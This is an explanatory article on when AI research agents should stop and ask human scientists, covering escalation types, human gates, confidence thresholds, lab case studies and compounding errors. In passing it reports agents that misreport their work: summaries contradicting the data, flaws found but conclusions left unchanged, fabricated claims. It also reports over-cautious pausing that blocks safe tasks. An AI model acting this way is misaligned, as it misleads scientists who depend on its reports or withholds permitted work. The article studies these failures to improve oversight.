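# When a research agent should stop and ask a human scientist

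## What does it mean for a research agent to stop and ask?

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps of research. Most consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, plus software that lets the model search the literature, run code or send instructions to laboratory machines. The agent plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next one, sometimes for weeks. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake in sorting the data on Monday may affect the conclusion on Friday. A scientist could catch many such mistakes, but doing so would take the scientist's time.

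Escalation is the agent's decision to stop and ask a person a question, or give them a choice, instead of acting on its own judgement. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of how language models make this decision, treats every action as an implicit decision not to ask. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) complain that agents usually proceed silently and leave no record of the assumptions they made to fill gaps. The absence of questions in an agent's log is therefore weak evidence that none arose during the work.

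### How much agents do alone in late 2026

In computational fields, agents can go from a problem to a finished paper. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that looks for the limitations of the best existing method, generates ideas for overcoming them, runs the experiments, and writes the paper and its code without human intervention. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a system that can run this way or alongside a researcher. Agents are starting to run physical experiments too. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory for brewer's yeast at Chalmers University in Sweden, where software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice, with minimal human intervention.

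People still steer a good deal of this work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. That figure counts steering by people, which is different from the agent asking questions. *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page from Harvard's Kempner Institute, calls full autonomy "largely at the pilot stage" and advises researchers to treat end-to-end results as leads to verify. This is more cautious than *ScientistTwo* but compatible with it, because a system can finish a paper alone and still produce one that somebody has to check. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey from December,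 Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to stay central to framing problems, judging results and taking responsibility for them.

### An invented project

Suppose a laboratory works on an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic. The enzyme fails when it gets hot, and the lead scientist tells a research agent to make it more heat-tolerant. (The laboratory and all its figures are invented.)

The agent reads two hundred papers on related enzymes and chooses the hypothesis that swapping certain building blocks near the enzyme's surface will keep it stable at higher temperatures. It cleans the data from a thousand old measurements in the laboratory's archive, which record melting temperature, the point at which half the enzyme molecules have lost their shape. It then fits a model that predicts melting temperature from the enzyme's sequence, orders twelve new variants from an outside supplier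 for $6,000, has a robot test them, and drafts a conclusion.

The agent can be uncertain about something different at each step. The goal is unclear at first, because "more heat-tolerant" might mean surviving a short burst at 80 degrees or working for a week at 60, and these may call for different variants. The goal can become unclear again late in the project, for instance if the toughest variant turns out to digest plastic more slowly. The papers disagree on a matter of fact, whether the enzyme needs calcium to be stable. In the archive, forty readings from a single week run four degrees above the rest, and the cause could be a faulty sensor, a different buffer (the salt solution that holds the enzyme) or a real effect. The agent also has to choose a method for testing its model. The model will look better on randomly chosen measurements than on whole families of enzymes held back from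 training, but only the harder test shows how it will do on unfamiliar families. When it is time to place the order, the agent may be quite sure which variants to buy and still have no permission to spend $6,000.

### Five kinds of request

An agent that stops can want quite different things from the person it stops for.

| Request | Example from the enzyme project | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
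| Clarify the goal | A short burst at 80 degrees, or a week at 60? | Lead scientist |
| Supply missing knowledge | What changed in the week of the forty high readings? | The technician who ran the instrument |
| Check a result | Is a predicted gain of nine degrees believable? | Technician for the measurement, lead scientist for its meaning |
| Approve an action | May the agent place the $6,000 order? | Whoever answers for the money and the risk, here the lead scientist |
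| Take over the task | The robot has jammed, or the evidence fits two rival conclusions | Technician for the jam, lead scientist for the conclusions |

Seniority is a poor guide to who should get the question. The technician may remember replacing a sensor that week, which the lead scientist may not know about. The A-Lab in Berkeley, a self-driving laboratory for new materials, already divides responsibilities in a similar way. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots halt and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. People also choose the direction of the research, which is a separate job.

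Missing knowledge is the difficult case because an agent can ask only about gaps it has detected. In *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang (2026) describes a Stanford geneticist who gave the research agent Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. The analysis revealed a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells only after the geneticist corrected Kosmos.

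The largest count of how often each request comes up is from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used 500,000 completed turns to classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped itself. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to ask about a vague request in 13%, because it lacked a password or other access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%. Claude itself did the classification, and Anthropic warns that some of the stops may have been unnecessary.

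A project much closer to the invented one had a different mix of interventions. In *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent studied how molecules on the surface of copper–zinc catalysts rearrange the metal beneath them, working from the first idea to the manuscript. People intervened 16 times over 13,679 tool calls (single uses of a program or instrument), or about once in 855 calls. Nine interventions were approvals or escalations at forks in the project, three corrected local technical faults, two changed the goal, one constrained the method and one was the initial specification. The system stored each technical correction as a reusable instruction, and none of those faults recurred, so the agent later needed people mostly to judge strategy. This was a single run, though, and its designers had placed human checkpoints at exactly such forks, so the large share of approvals and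 escalations may reflect the design as much as the needs of research.

### What else an agent can do with a doubt

The agent can also carry on and state a caveat, gather more evidence, or give up the task. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes four responses to missing information: asking and waiting, proceeding while asking, proceeding with assumptions flagged, and proceeding with them unflagged, so that a guess reads as an established fact. Proceeding while asking suits research rather well. The enzyme agent can message the technician about the forty readings and keep reading papers until the answer arrives.

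A caveat works where the later steps are easy to redo, provided somebody reads it. For example, the agent could fit its model with and without the forty readings, report both versions and leave the choice open. A caveat helps little with the order, because a note in the final report does not recover the $6,000.

More evidence can settle a doubt about the facts, though an agent may need a person's approval to gather it. In the copper–zinc project, the draft's central claim was that the shape of the crystal face decided whether formate, a small molecule on the surface, drew zinc upwards. A separate auditing agent noticed that the two faces being compared also had different densities of formate. A person approved redirecting computing time to new calculations at matched densities, and the results overturned the claim before publication. But more evidence can't settle every doubt. Anthropic,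 in a post on trustworthy agents, distinguishes gaps that an agent can research for itself from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. For example, an experiment on the enzyme can't show which kind of heat tolerance the lead scientist had in mind.

An agent that stops to ask pauses the task rather than abandoning it. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's scheme, a pause blocks only the agent's next action. The agent then asks for the missing item, runs one limited check, or hands the decision to a person with an account of what it tried and what remains to be decided. The requirements of the action itself trigger the pause. For example, a payroll tool needs an employee number, so the agent stops if a request lacks one, however confident the model may be. Research has fewer explicit requirements like this. A supplier's order form has a field for quantity, but nothing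 on it would stop an agent whose hypothesis isn't worth testing.

### Human gates and uncertainty-triggered pauses

A human gate is a fixed point in a workflow that the agent cannot pass without a person's decision. An uncertainty-triggered pause occurs only when the agent's estimated uncertainty is high. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage research system that includes both. In "Gate-Only" mode, the system always halts at literature screening, experiment design and the final quality review. Its "SmartPause" mechanism estimates uncertainty at every stage and halts when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts so that the system pauses more at stages where the researcher often overrules it and less where the researcher nearly always approves.

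Other designs have the agent stop at different points. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) have it pause between rounds of research so the scientist can select, edit or replace the next hypothesis. Within a round, the agent runs the analyses unattended. Queen and colleagues reason that language models have done well at clearly bounded coding but less well at generating hypotheses, so expert attention should go to the hypotheses. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the pauses depend on the situation. After each cycle, a gatekeeping agent stops the work if findings on the main hypothesis contradict each other, if the request could mean several things, if the possible next steps exclude one another, if the same evidence supports competing conclusions, or if more research would add little.

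The main argument for gates is that they work whether or not the agent is in doubt. Suppose the enzyme agent is 99% confident, and wrong, that the forty high readings come from a faulty sensor. With only a triggered pause, it would delete them. A gate after data cleaning would stop it, but would also stop every project whose archive was in order. Anthropic observes that repeated approval prompts sometimes make users inattentive, so its coding agent can ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Inattention could also harm SmartPause, because a researcher who approves without reading would teach it to stop asking. Liu and colleagues got their best results with human input at a few important decisions, rather than with full autonomy or approval of every step.

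### Confidence and the two kinds of error

In a triggered pause, the agent asks a human when its confidence falls below a set level, called the escalation threshold. Confidence is the agent's estimate of the probability that a claim or step is correct. The model can state this estimate directly, or a program can infer it from repeated attempts. Its usefulness depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If confidence is well calibrated, claims given 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right claims from wrong ones.

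Suppose 100 readings in the enzyme archive don't record which buffer was used, and the laboratory has used five over the years. An agent fills in all 100 labels with 80% confidence in each, and 80 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence is the same for every label, the agent can't use that confidence to choose which ones to send to the technician. If it asks about 20 at random, about 16 of its 20 mistakes will remain.

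Another agent also gets 80 of the 100 labels right. It gives 95% confidence to 80 labels and gets 76 of them right, and gives 20% confidence to the other 20 and gets four right. It is just as well calibrated, but it also discriminates between right and wrong labels. If it asks whenever its confidence is below 50%, it asks about those 20 and keeps the other 80, four of which are wrong.

Those four mistakes are missed escalations, where the agent went on when it should have asked. The four correct labels among the 20 it asked about are needless escalations, where it could safely have gone on. Both counts rely on hindsight. At 20% confidence the agent was doing no better than picking a buffer at random, so asking was sensible even when its pick happened to be right. Counting this way also treats every wrong label as worth a question, whereas *Act or Escalate?* sets the threshold by weighing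 the harm from an error against the person's labour.

Measuring only one of these errors can make a bad agent look good. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested models on 120 simulated office and server tasks where the agent should stop and 24 where it should proceed. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o stopped in 53.3% of the hazardous cases and completed 79.2% of the safe ones. After the researchers added a written instruction to pause when in doubt, it stopped in 83.3% of the hazardous cases but completed only one of the safe ones. An agent that asks often also doesn't necessarily ask good questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, though some of these may have been confirmations the user wanted.

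Newer models have improved more clearly in calibration than in discrimination. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on a set of general research and reasoning tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent that has to choose which of its hundred labels to send to the technician would benefit more from better discrimination than from better calibration.

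## What has gone wrong in automated research, and would a question have helped?

A question can prevent a mistake only if the agent has some reason to ask it and somebody else knows the answer. Published accounts of a few automated projects are detailed enough to check both conditions. Sometimes the agent had everything it needed to notice the fault, but sometimes the fault never showed up in the data it received, and only a person looking at the instrument or the raw signal could have found it.

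### A-Lab's disputed compounds

The best-known dispute is about A-Lab, the self-driving laboratory in Berkeley. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made dozens of new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, then recorded each product's X-ray diffraction pattern, a curve whose peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared the curve with those expected from candidate compounds to determine whether the robots had made the target.

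In 2024 Leeman and colleagues, a group of outside chemists, published a critique of this X-ray analysis. They argued that the software had accepted poor fits and that many of the products were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same positions at random. In the predicted compounds each metal has its own position, but the two kinds of structure can give very similar curves. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had found no new materials.

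A correction to the A-Lab paper followed. Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, count 40 claims of success in the published results. A manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of them and was inconclusive on the other 4. This contradicts the critics less than it seems to, because a laboratory can make its target without being the first to make it.

A-Lab's software can calculate how good each fit is, so it could have sent the worst fits to a crystallographer. The disordered compounds are a harder problem. If the list of candidates holds only ordered structures, the software will pick the best of the wrong options, and the fit may be good enough to raise no doubt. Shah and Kartik point out that automated laboratories of this type give no signal when the right answer is missing from the list, although their statistical check of A-Lab's old data did flag all four inconclusive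 claims. Requiring human review before publication would have given an expert 40 curves to check, which seems a modest amount of work for a paper whose main claim depended on them.

### Silent errors in a search for catalysts

*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, compares a language model with a team of chemists at finding a recipe for a catalyst that uses light to release hydrogen from water. Recipes could use 25 ingredients, and a mobile robot made and tested them in batches of 16. The model, OpenAI's since superseded GPT-5.1, chose the first 23 batches. The chemists and the model then each chose ten more batches (160 experiments), both starting from those results.

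The chemists spent about 35 person-hours on their choices. Their best recipe produced 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour, averaged over 15 repeat tests, while the best recipes from two runs of the model averaged 117 and 103. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model searched only a narrow range of recipes and made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The details are in the Liverpool group's error log.

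| When | What the model did | What it already had |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first batch | Counted the whole mass of a platinum salt as platinum, which makes up only about 40% of it | The salt's chemical formula |
| Batch 13 | Proposed the same 16 recipes as in batch 12 | The recipes from batch 12 |
| Summary of batch 15 | Reported that small changes to the best recipe made little difference, although halving the detergent cost almost half the hydrogen | The measurements showing the loss |
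| Summary of batch 29 | Went back to a recipe with 0.5 mL of platinum solution, although the best recipe under the current conditions used 1.25 mL | The results since the conditions changed |

The model could have stopped in all four cases, because it had the information that would have exposed the mistake, but it may not have had a reason to. Yeow and colleagues restarted the model 20 times with the same background files. It tried to calculate the amount of platinum in seven of those restarts, and often made the same mistake. An uncertainty-triggered pause that relies on comparing repeated attempts could therefore have missed the error, because several attempts would have agreed on the wrong answer. A chemist who read the calculation would probably have spotted it within a minute. This supports having a human gate at the start of a project, before hundreds of experiments depend on one conversion.

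The duplicated batch needed less human attention. An ordinary program can compare two lists of recipes and halt if they match. A person might still have had to confirm that the repetition was a mistake, because the researchers had told the model to repeat some experiments to measure the noise.

The claim about the detergent lasted longer. The model did not identify the smaller amount as harmful until its summary of batch 19. A question to a chemist in batch 15 might have helped, but only if it had asked the chemist to check the conclusion against the data. A chemist who saw only the summary would have had no reason to object.

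The lapse in batch 29 did more damage because it affected all four batches that remained in that run. Yeow and colleagues blame the limit on how much text the model could take in at once, combined with a failure of its data analysis program. Because that failure was visible, software around the model could have halted the project and asked a person to restart it, without estimating the model's confidence. Instead, the model wrote a summary. When the researchers reran the last four batches with a new prompt, the old platinum volume reappeared in the first and last.

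In a separate run, people watched for this problem. The analysis failed in four of the ten batches, and each time somebody restarted the batch. Yet this run's best recipe averaged only 103 micromoles an hour, the lowest of the three. It also tried the fewest different recipes, 64, against 75 in the model's other run and 88 for the chemists. A single run can't show that the monitoring did any harm, because the model's choices vary a good deal from run to run. But the result is a warning against expecting too much from catching errors, since the model may still search in the wrong place after a failed analysis is restarted.

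### When the fault is missing from the data

The same project had a measurement problem that the model could not have found by checking its own reasoning. A gas chromatograph measured the hydrogen from each recipe. It draws a peak for each gas in the sample, and the area under the peak gives the amount. Above roughly 8.75 micromoles of hydrogen, the detector saturated, so the readings for the best recipes could be too low. People could see this on the chromatograms, where the hydrogen peak had begun to split in two, but the model received only the peak areas.

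The robot had run 20 batches, or 320 experiments, by the time the researchers changed the procedure. They cut the time under the lamp from 60 minutes to 15, which kept the amounts of hydrogen lower, and suggested that the model use the next three batches to remeasure its better recipes. A question about any single reading would have been hard to justify, because each one looked ordinary. But before the first batch, the model could have asked what range the detector could measure and whether anyone would check the high readings. Experienced chemists ask such questions about an unfamiliar instrument even when they don't suspect a fault.

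The model also could not see the vials. The researchers noticed by eye that adding the detergent, sodium dodecyl sulfate, changed the mixture. Later tests showed that the catalyst's particles were mostly tens of nanometres across without the detergent and several thousand with it. The researchers did not tell the model what they had seen, to keep its comparison with the chemists fair, but they followed it up themselves and found that two similar detergents worked at least as well. In a normal project, it would have helped the model to ask regularly, "did you notice anything about the samples?", although the answer would usually have been no.

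### A missing reading and a shifted light

La Agente Óptima, the system that Möller and colleagues built, divides the work between a language model and a conventional optimisation program. The language model sets up the project and handles anything that needs interpretation. The optimisation program chooses most of the experiments, using a statistical model of the results so far.

In one test, the agent had to find a mixture of ethanol and the same detergent, sodium dodecyl sulfate, whose droplets met a surface at an angle within one degree of 65 degrees. A droplet with a small angle spreads out, and one with an angle near 180 degrees sits on the surface as a bead. The operator approved the work in small steps.

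The agent's program recorded every failed experiment as a reading of 180 degrees so the optimiser would avoid it. When the optimiser proposed a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the laboratory could not prepare, the program recorded 180 degrees for that too. The next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. The agent worked out that the practical limit was about 50% and lowered the ethanol limit with the operator's approval.

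But the program also entered 180 degrees for two mixtures that the laboratory could prepare. They contained 30–36% ethanol and were close to the best results at that point. The instrument had returned no reading for either, and the false values steered the optimiser away from a promising region. The experimentalist traced the missing readings to a backlight that had shifted slightly, which interfered with the software that traces the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent this during the project.

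When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data. It proposed a new campaign that reused the 18 valid measurements, retried a failed mixture up to twice, and kept any remaining failures out of the optimiser. The operator agreed, and the next five rounds ran without a failure.

In their abstract, Möller and colleagues credit the agent with identifying and correcting a measurement failure during the run. That is a little generous, since the agent corrected how its own program recorded failures, but a person found the physical fault. Both repairs mattered, because placing the light perfectly would not have removed the 180-degree rule from the code.

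A question would have helped here, and the agent had good reason to ask one because the instrument had given no reading for a mixture that should have worked, close to the best mixtures so far. It only needed to ask, "Has anything changed at the instrument?" The experimentalist could have checked. Möller and colleagues suggest giving agents access to camera images and the state of the equipment. This would save the person some diagnostic work, but in a laboratory like this one somebody would still have to move the light back.

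The agent did better at the end of the project. With time for one last experiment, it chose the highest ethanol content the laboratory could prepare and got 67.8 degrees. It concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach 65 degrees, and recommended repeat measurements and a different set of ingredients before any more optimisation. Möller and colleagues call this inference correct. A single reading at the edge of the range is fairly weak evidence for it, but the agent was right to hand the decision back either way. More rounds of the same search would have taken more time, and only the scientist could decide whether to change the ingredients or accept 67.8 degrees.

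### A question asked too late, and a pause that paid off

Möller and colleagues also ran the agent for five days on a flow-chemistry platform, where reagents react while passing through a tube. The reaction attaches a group containing fluorine to a molecule, and a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument then measures how much product has formed. The researchers published much of the conversation between the agent and its operator, so readers can see what information the agent had before each fault.

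The first fault was avoidable. While the first experiment was waiting to run, the operator asked which kind of NMR analysis the agent would use. At the end of a long answer, the agent said that the platform's default setting might be wrong for a product containing fluorine and might be worth checking after the first result. The experiment then failed with an error rejecting the measurement time of 1.64 seconds. By the time the agent asked the platform to stop, its program had already queued a duplicate with the same flaw. The agent changed the time to 1.6 seconds.

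The operator found the real cause. The agent had left the NMR instrument on its default hydrogen setting, and 1.64 seconds was a valid time only for the fluorine setting. The agent corrected the setting but kept its unnecessary change to the time, so the operator had to correct the agent again.

So the agent had identified the right doubt before it had any result. It treated the doubt as a caveat to revisit, when a one-line question could have prevented the failure. The experiment was already in the queue, but the robot was still preparing the platform, so there may have been time to cancel it. The error message also made the fault look simpler than it was. It listed the permitted times, so it was reasonable to choose the nearest one, but that was the wrong way to handle the problem.

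A later stop worked much better. One experiment gave a reading of 25.0% yield, meaning the share of the starting material that became product, but the platform's own quality check rejected the analysis. The agent's program paused the campaign and kept the reading out of the optimiser. The agent then offered the operator three choices:

- discard the experiment and move on to another
- accept the reading if an NMR expert confirmed it
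- run the same experiment again, in case the measurement was at fault

The operator chose to run the experiment again. This time the analysis passed, with a yield of 48.5%, the highest of the campaign so far. If the operator had accepted the original reading, the optimiser would have scored its best recipe at about half its actual yield. Discarding the experiment might have lost the recipe altogether. Asking required one short reply from the operator and another experiment, in a campaign where results arrived about once an hour.

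The program paused here because it had a fixed rule to stop when an analysis failed its quality check, regardless of the model's confidence. The language model made the question quick to answer by explaining that the instrument had found a product peak, unlike in the empty results the operator had warned about, and by describing what each choice would involve.

The stopping rule for yields of zero was more lenient. The operator had told the agent that it could stop after five or six in a row, and the agent set the limit at five. A single zero is ambiguous, because some recipes produce nothing. The first valid experiment of the campaign gave a yield of exactly zero, and the platform marked the analysis as passed. At the operator's request, the agent examined the raw spectrum and found that the instrument had run the intended measurement and that there was no clear product peak. Stopping the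 whole campaign would have been a needless escalation, and the experiments continued while the agent and the operator investigated.

Waiting for five zeros could also let a broken instrument waste five hours of work overnight, because each experiment took about an hour. Only two of the campaign's valid experiments had zero yields, so the campaign provides no evidence on whether five was a good threshold. The agent could have inspected the raw spectrum after every zero without waiting for the operator to suggest it, and asked for help only if the spectrum looked wrong.

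### Dropped vials and inaccurate doses

Software can often detect physical faults more easily than errors of reasoning, provided the laboratory measures the right thing. The robot system in Liverpool recorded how much of each ingredient it dispensed. Yeow and colleagues compared these amounts with the recipes across 912 experiments, including those the chemists had chosen. In 53 of 4,669 doses, the error was at least as large as the smallest step between two recipes, so the robot had in effect made a different recipe.

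Most errors that large involved powders. They occurred in 40 of 143 powder doses (28%), compared with 13 of 4,526 liquid doses (0.3%). The model received the actual amounts along with the results and accounted for the differences when it estimated how noisy the experiments were. Asking about every bad dose would have wasted time. The agent can attribute the result to the recipe the robot actually made, and call a person if the errors become frequent.

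A dropped vial is different because someone or something has to pick it up. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could do this remotely. They staged three faults: a robot that halted halfway through moving a vial, a missing vial holder, and a vial that had fallen over after the gripper dropped it. Six men with little remote-control experience together made 86 attempts to fix these faults with a robotic arm, using its wrist camera and a 3D mouse.

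The attempts often failed. Operators fixed the halted transfer, which was meant to be the easiest fault, 71% of the time when a single knob controlled every movement of the arm, and 86% of the time when some of the rotations were moved to separate keys. An attempt counted as a failure if the arm hit something, pushed too hard or reached too far, so a rescue could cause an accident. Practice helped in another experiment, where eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half of the attempts succeeded in the first two rounds, but all of them did by the sixth.

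These faults were staged, and the operators knew in advance that something needed fixing. The experiments show what can happen after an operator is called in to help, but not how often robots drop vials or whether a robot would detect that it had dropped one. The number of operators was also small. Still, the learning curve suggests a practical difficulty, since operators will get little practice in a laboratory that rarely needs their help.

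There is little public data on real accidents. Wu and colleagues name misaligned robots, spills and unintended movements as hazards, but their data come from the staged tests. Sisson's description of A-Lab's night-time alerts shows that racks jam and samples spill, but not how often. The Liverpool records give rates for inaccurate doses, but not for collisions or breakages. These sources are not enough to estimate how often a laboratory should expect accidents, or how many of them an earlier question would have prevented. Better accident logs would help, but a log of alarms would still have missed the saturated detector, which kept returning ordinary-looking numbers.

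## How do small errors add up along a chain of research steps?

Most of the faults described so far included a moment when a question might have helped. A long project can also go wrong without such a moment, because small risks add up even when each step looks safe.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose the enzyme project has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and the conclusion needs all of them to be right. The chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent that asks only when its confidence in a single step falls below 90% would never ask, even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated. It applies the threshold to each step separately, but the scientist cares about the conclusion.

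The agent could instead keep a running product and ask when it falls below, say, 75%. The product is 77% after five steps and 74% after six, so the first question comes at the sixth step. If a person then checked all six steps and corrected any errors, the product would reset, and the next questions would come at the twelfth and eighteenth steps. The project would end with two unchecked steps and a 90% chance that everything was right. This optimistically assumes that the person never misses an error.

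How much small errors add up depends heavily on what counts as a step. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, recorded 800 runs on 100 tasks, most of them drawn from recent scientific papers, and the average run took 92 steps. If each step had a 95% chance of being right, fewer than 1% of runs of that length would be free of errors. A 75% chance of an error-free run would require each step to be 99.7% reliable. But a step in those runs is roughly one use of a tool, and an agent can often repeat a failed search or a crashed script without affecting the conclusion. It therefore makes more sense to count the claims and decisions that the conclusion relies on.

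### What checks can achieve

Now suppose the agent checks each step as it goes and fixes 80% of the errors. Each step then ends up wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to about 82%.

| Steps completed | Chance that all are right, without checks | With checks that repair 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
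| 20 | 36% | 82% |

With these checks, the running product would stay above 75% until the 29th step, so the agent could finish the project without asking anyone. The timing of the checks doesn't change the percentages, but it does affect how much work repairs take. If the agent checks only at the end, an error at the second step may have 18 later steps built on it.

Checks can also damage correct work. If each check repairs 80% of the wrong steps but breaks 1% of the correct ones, the chance that every step is right falls from 82% to 67%. If checks find errors but the agent doesn't fix them, the chance stays at 36%. Fei and colleagues report that in 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. An AI judge counted these cases, and the researchers consider its verdicts on this type of failure less certain than its others,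 but even half that rate would be high. They suggest that software could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. The software could also send the flaw to a scientist, since the agent has already written most of the question by explaining why its result is unsound.

### When errors share a cause

The 36% figure is based on the assumption that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Without that assumption, the chance that all 20 steps are right can be anywhere from 0 to 95%, even though each step is still 95% reliable.

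The chance that all 20 steps are right is 95% if errors always happen together. All the steps are then wrong in the other 5% of projects, perhaps because the agent used the wrong dataset from the start. The chance is 0 if every project contains exactly one error, which is possible because 20 steps at 5% each add up to 100%. This second case seems unlikely in a real laboratory. The average is one error per project in both cases, and also when errors are independent, so the agent can't use the average to tell which case it is in.

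Most real projects probably fall between independent errors and complete overlap. Suppose each of the 20 steps has a 5% chance of being wrong, which includes a 3% chance that the agent has the wrong version of the enzyme archive and so gets every step wrong. If the other errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is about 64%. A misread paper can have the same effect as a wrong dataset. An agent that misreads the evidence on calcium may choose the wrong buffer for the robot's tests and then misinterpret the results. Correcting one sentence in the agent's notes would have prevented both errors, though a reviewer might count them separately.

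Shared causes of error weaken checks too, because a second copy of the model may repeat the first one's mistake, as with the platinum salt in Liverpool. They also change how much asking a question helps. A perfect answer about one step raises the chance of a flawless project from 36% to only 38% if the errors are independent, but a perfect answer about a dataset removes the whole risk if all the errors come from it.

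### Which early errors reach the conclusion?

Errors seem to start early. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records from AI systems doing scientific tasks, includes 116 runs with at least one error. In 68.1% of those, the first error came at the first use of a tool, partly because the agent's first substantive action is usually to call a tool.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six systems that search the web and write reports, using 100 questions chosen because they were likely to provoke false claims. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, over 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. But in the five systems that revealed their plans, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions were based on false claims, although the systems fabricated roughly 10–15% of their claims. False claims can also lead to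 other false claims, so errors probably spread more than the percentages for actions suggest.

Many errors also arise late. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes in the final reports of three multi-agent systems. Most began with the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, though a substantial share came from agents further down. In two of the systems, citation errors by the orchestrator made up 70% and 99% of all mistakes. Someone can usually correct a citation without redoing the research.

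An early error can also leave the conclusion intact. If an instrument reads four degrees high for every variant of the enzyme, all the melting temperatures are wrong but their order is right. If the prediction model is poor but the robot measures a large gain in one variant, the gain is still real. So the 36% is the chance that every step is right, and the chance that the conclusion is right may be higher. But Fei and colleagues found a success reached for the wrong reason in 43.8% of runs, and the method might fail when a scientist reuses it after such a success.

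### Finding the claim that most work rests on

An agent needs to know what each claim depends on to tell which errors would spread, because its confidence in each step doesn't show this. Research steps form a branching graph rather than a chain. Claims from the literature feed into hypotheses, analyses feed into several later decisions, and some branches meet again at the conclusion.

Some research agents already store their work this way. *CausalSmith* (2026), which describes a system that proves theorems about causal inference, reports that a typical finished result has about a hundred statements and a few hundred links between them. The system marks which statements it has to prove and which it has taken from the literature. A language model can also draw the graph for work that is already written up. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) includes a prompt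 for making a model list every dependency between numbered claims, even unstated ones and those in faulty reasoning. In one example, the third of five claims factorises a quadratic expression wrongly, so the fourth gives the wrong roots and the fifth gives the wrong sum.

The agent can find the claim that supports the most later work by following the links forward from each claim and counting the claims it reaches. *Recursive Governance* (2026) applies the same idea to find every agent that directly or indirectly uses the output of a failed one. But this count is too high if some of those claims have other support. The system in *AutoResearch* (2026) therefore records each set of evidence that would be enough on its own to support a claim, and the premises the claim can't do without. If one set fails, another complete set can still support the claim. If none is left, the system automatically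 marks the claim as stale, but a scientist still has to judge whether a set of evidence is enough.

Here is how this might look for part of the enzyme project.

| Claim | What it rests on | Later claims that fall if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The forty high readings come from a faulty sensor | Instrument records | Cleaned data, prediction model, choice of variants |
| The cleaned data are sound | The claim about the sensor | Prediction model, choice of variants |
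| The prediction model ranks new variants well | The cleaned data | Choice of variants |
| Changes near the surface add stability | Papers on related enzymes, or the prediction model | Choice of variants |
| The twelve variants are worth ordering | The prediction model and the claim about surface changes | None |
| The enzyme needs calcium | Published papers | Choice of test buffer |
| The test buffer is suitable | The claim about calcium | None |

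More of the work depends on the claim about the sensor than on any other claim, because three later claims would lose their support if it were wrong. Counting by links alone would give four, since the prediction model also supports the claim about surface changes, but the papers are enough to support that claim without the model.

The best thing to ask about also depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong. If it is 90% sure about the sensor and 60% sure about calcium, it can expect to lose 0.3 later claims to an error about the sensor and 0.4 to one about calcium, which favors asking about calcium. This estimate is only a starting point because it treats a $6,000 order and a choice of buffer as equal losses and leaves out the burden of asking.

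The links between sources and claims can also be wrong. *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflow* (2026) proposes labelling each link as supporting, qualifying, contradicting or insufficient, because a citation alone doesn't show that the source supports the claim.

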